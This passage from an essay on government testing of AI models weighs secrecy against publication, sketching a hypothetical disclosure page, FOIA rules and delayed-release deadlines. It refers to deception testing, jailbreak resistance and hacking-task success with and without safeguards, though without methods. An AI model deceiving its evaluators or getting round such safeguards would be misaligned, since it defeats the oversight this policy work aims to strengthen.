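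The ministry could own the secure hardware and keep it in a classified building. The ministry would no longer need to trust a cloud company, but the developer would have to trust that the chip could withstand attacks by an owner with unlimited time. Many developers would probably accept this for a short test but refuse it for a permanent installation.

Secret tests also make faults harder to fix, because the developer is not allowed to see the tests that revealed them. If an AI assistant that plans supply convoys fails on a real war plan, the ministry could invent a convoy problem that causes the same failure and send that to the developer.

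### What evaluators could publish

The public doesn't need a model's weights to judge whether a government tested it properly. After each evaluation, an agency could publish a page like this hypothetical one:

- **Access.** Four evaluators had 15 working days with one version of the model, with and without its safeguards. They could query it but couldn't see its internal activity.
- **Refusals.** The developer declined to provide records of its training data and two of its six internal reports on deception.
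- **Methods.** The evaluators ran 3,000 tasks in hacking, chemistry and deception, and experts graded a random tenth of the answers.
- **Findings.** The model completed 40% of the hacking tasks without its safeguards and 3% with them. The missing reports prevented any firm conclusion about deception.
- **Changes.** The developer asked for three redactions, and the agency accepted one.

This page would be of little use to a competitor and wouldn't give an attacker a working method. But readers would know from it that the result doesn't rule out deception. The list of refusals is particularly useful because it puts some pressure on a developer that isn't legally required to cooperate.

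Government evaluators already know how to write such findings. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, CAISI reported that the safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US comparison models, but that the model was potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese models of its kind. CAISI reported this without revealing the questions. However, it doesn't depend on that model's developer for access, so it had less to lose by publishing.

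Exemption 4 probably wouldn't prevent an agency from publishing most of this page, because much of it arguably isn't commercial information. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* cites a case in which a court found that even details of a company's compliance programme, including its internal analysis of misconduct, weren't commercial. A developer could still object that a particular finding reveals how its model works, as Boeing did about the FAA's comments on the 737 MAX. The agency would then have to consider that passage separately.

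The essay also supports calls for agencies to publish more without waiting for requests, but notes that agencies' willingness varies between administrations. An agreement with a developer should therefore state what the agency will publish and when. It could allow a fixed delay, such as 60 days, so that the developer can repair a flaw before attackers read about it. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a bad result private by never finishing the repair.

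Publication could still make some developers less willing to volunteer for evaluation. This is the best argument for secrecy, and it is stronger for AI than for aircraft, because Boeing had to deal with the FAA whatever its disclosure rules. But an evaluation known only to the agency and the developer can't reassure the public, and it gives the developer little reason to act on the findings. An agency could reasonably publish less detail to keep a developer's cooperation, but it shouldn't agree to hide the scope of its access or the developer's refusals.

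A defence ministry has to withhold more, since an enemy could use a published failure rate to predict when mistakes are likely. It could give the full report to a legislative committee and a few outside experts with security clearances, and publish only how much access the evaluators had, what they were refused, and whether the product met the standard set before testing. The experts could state publicly whether they agree with the ministry's conclusion, without explaining why.
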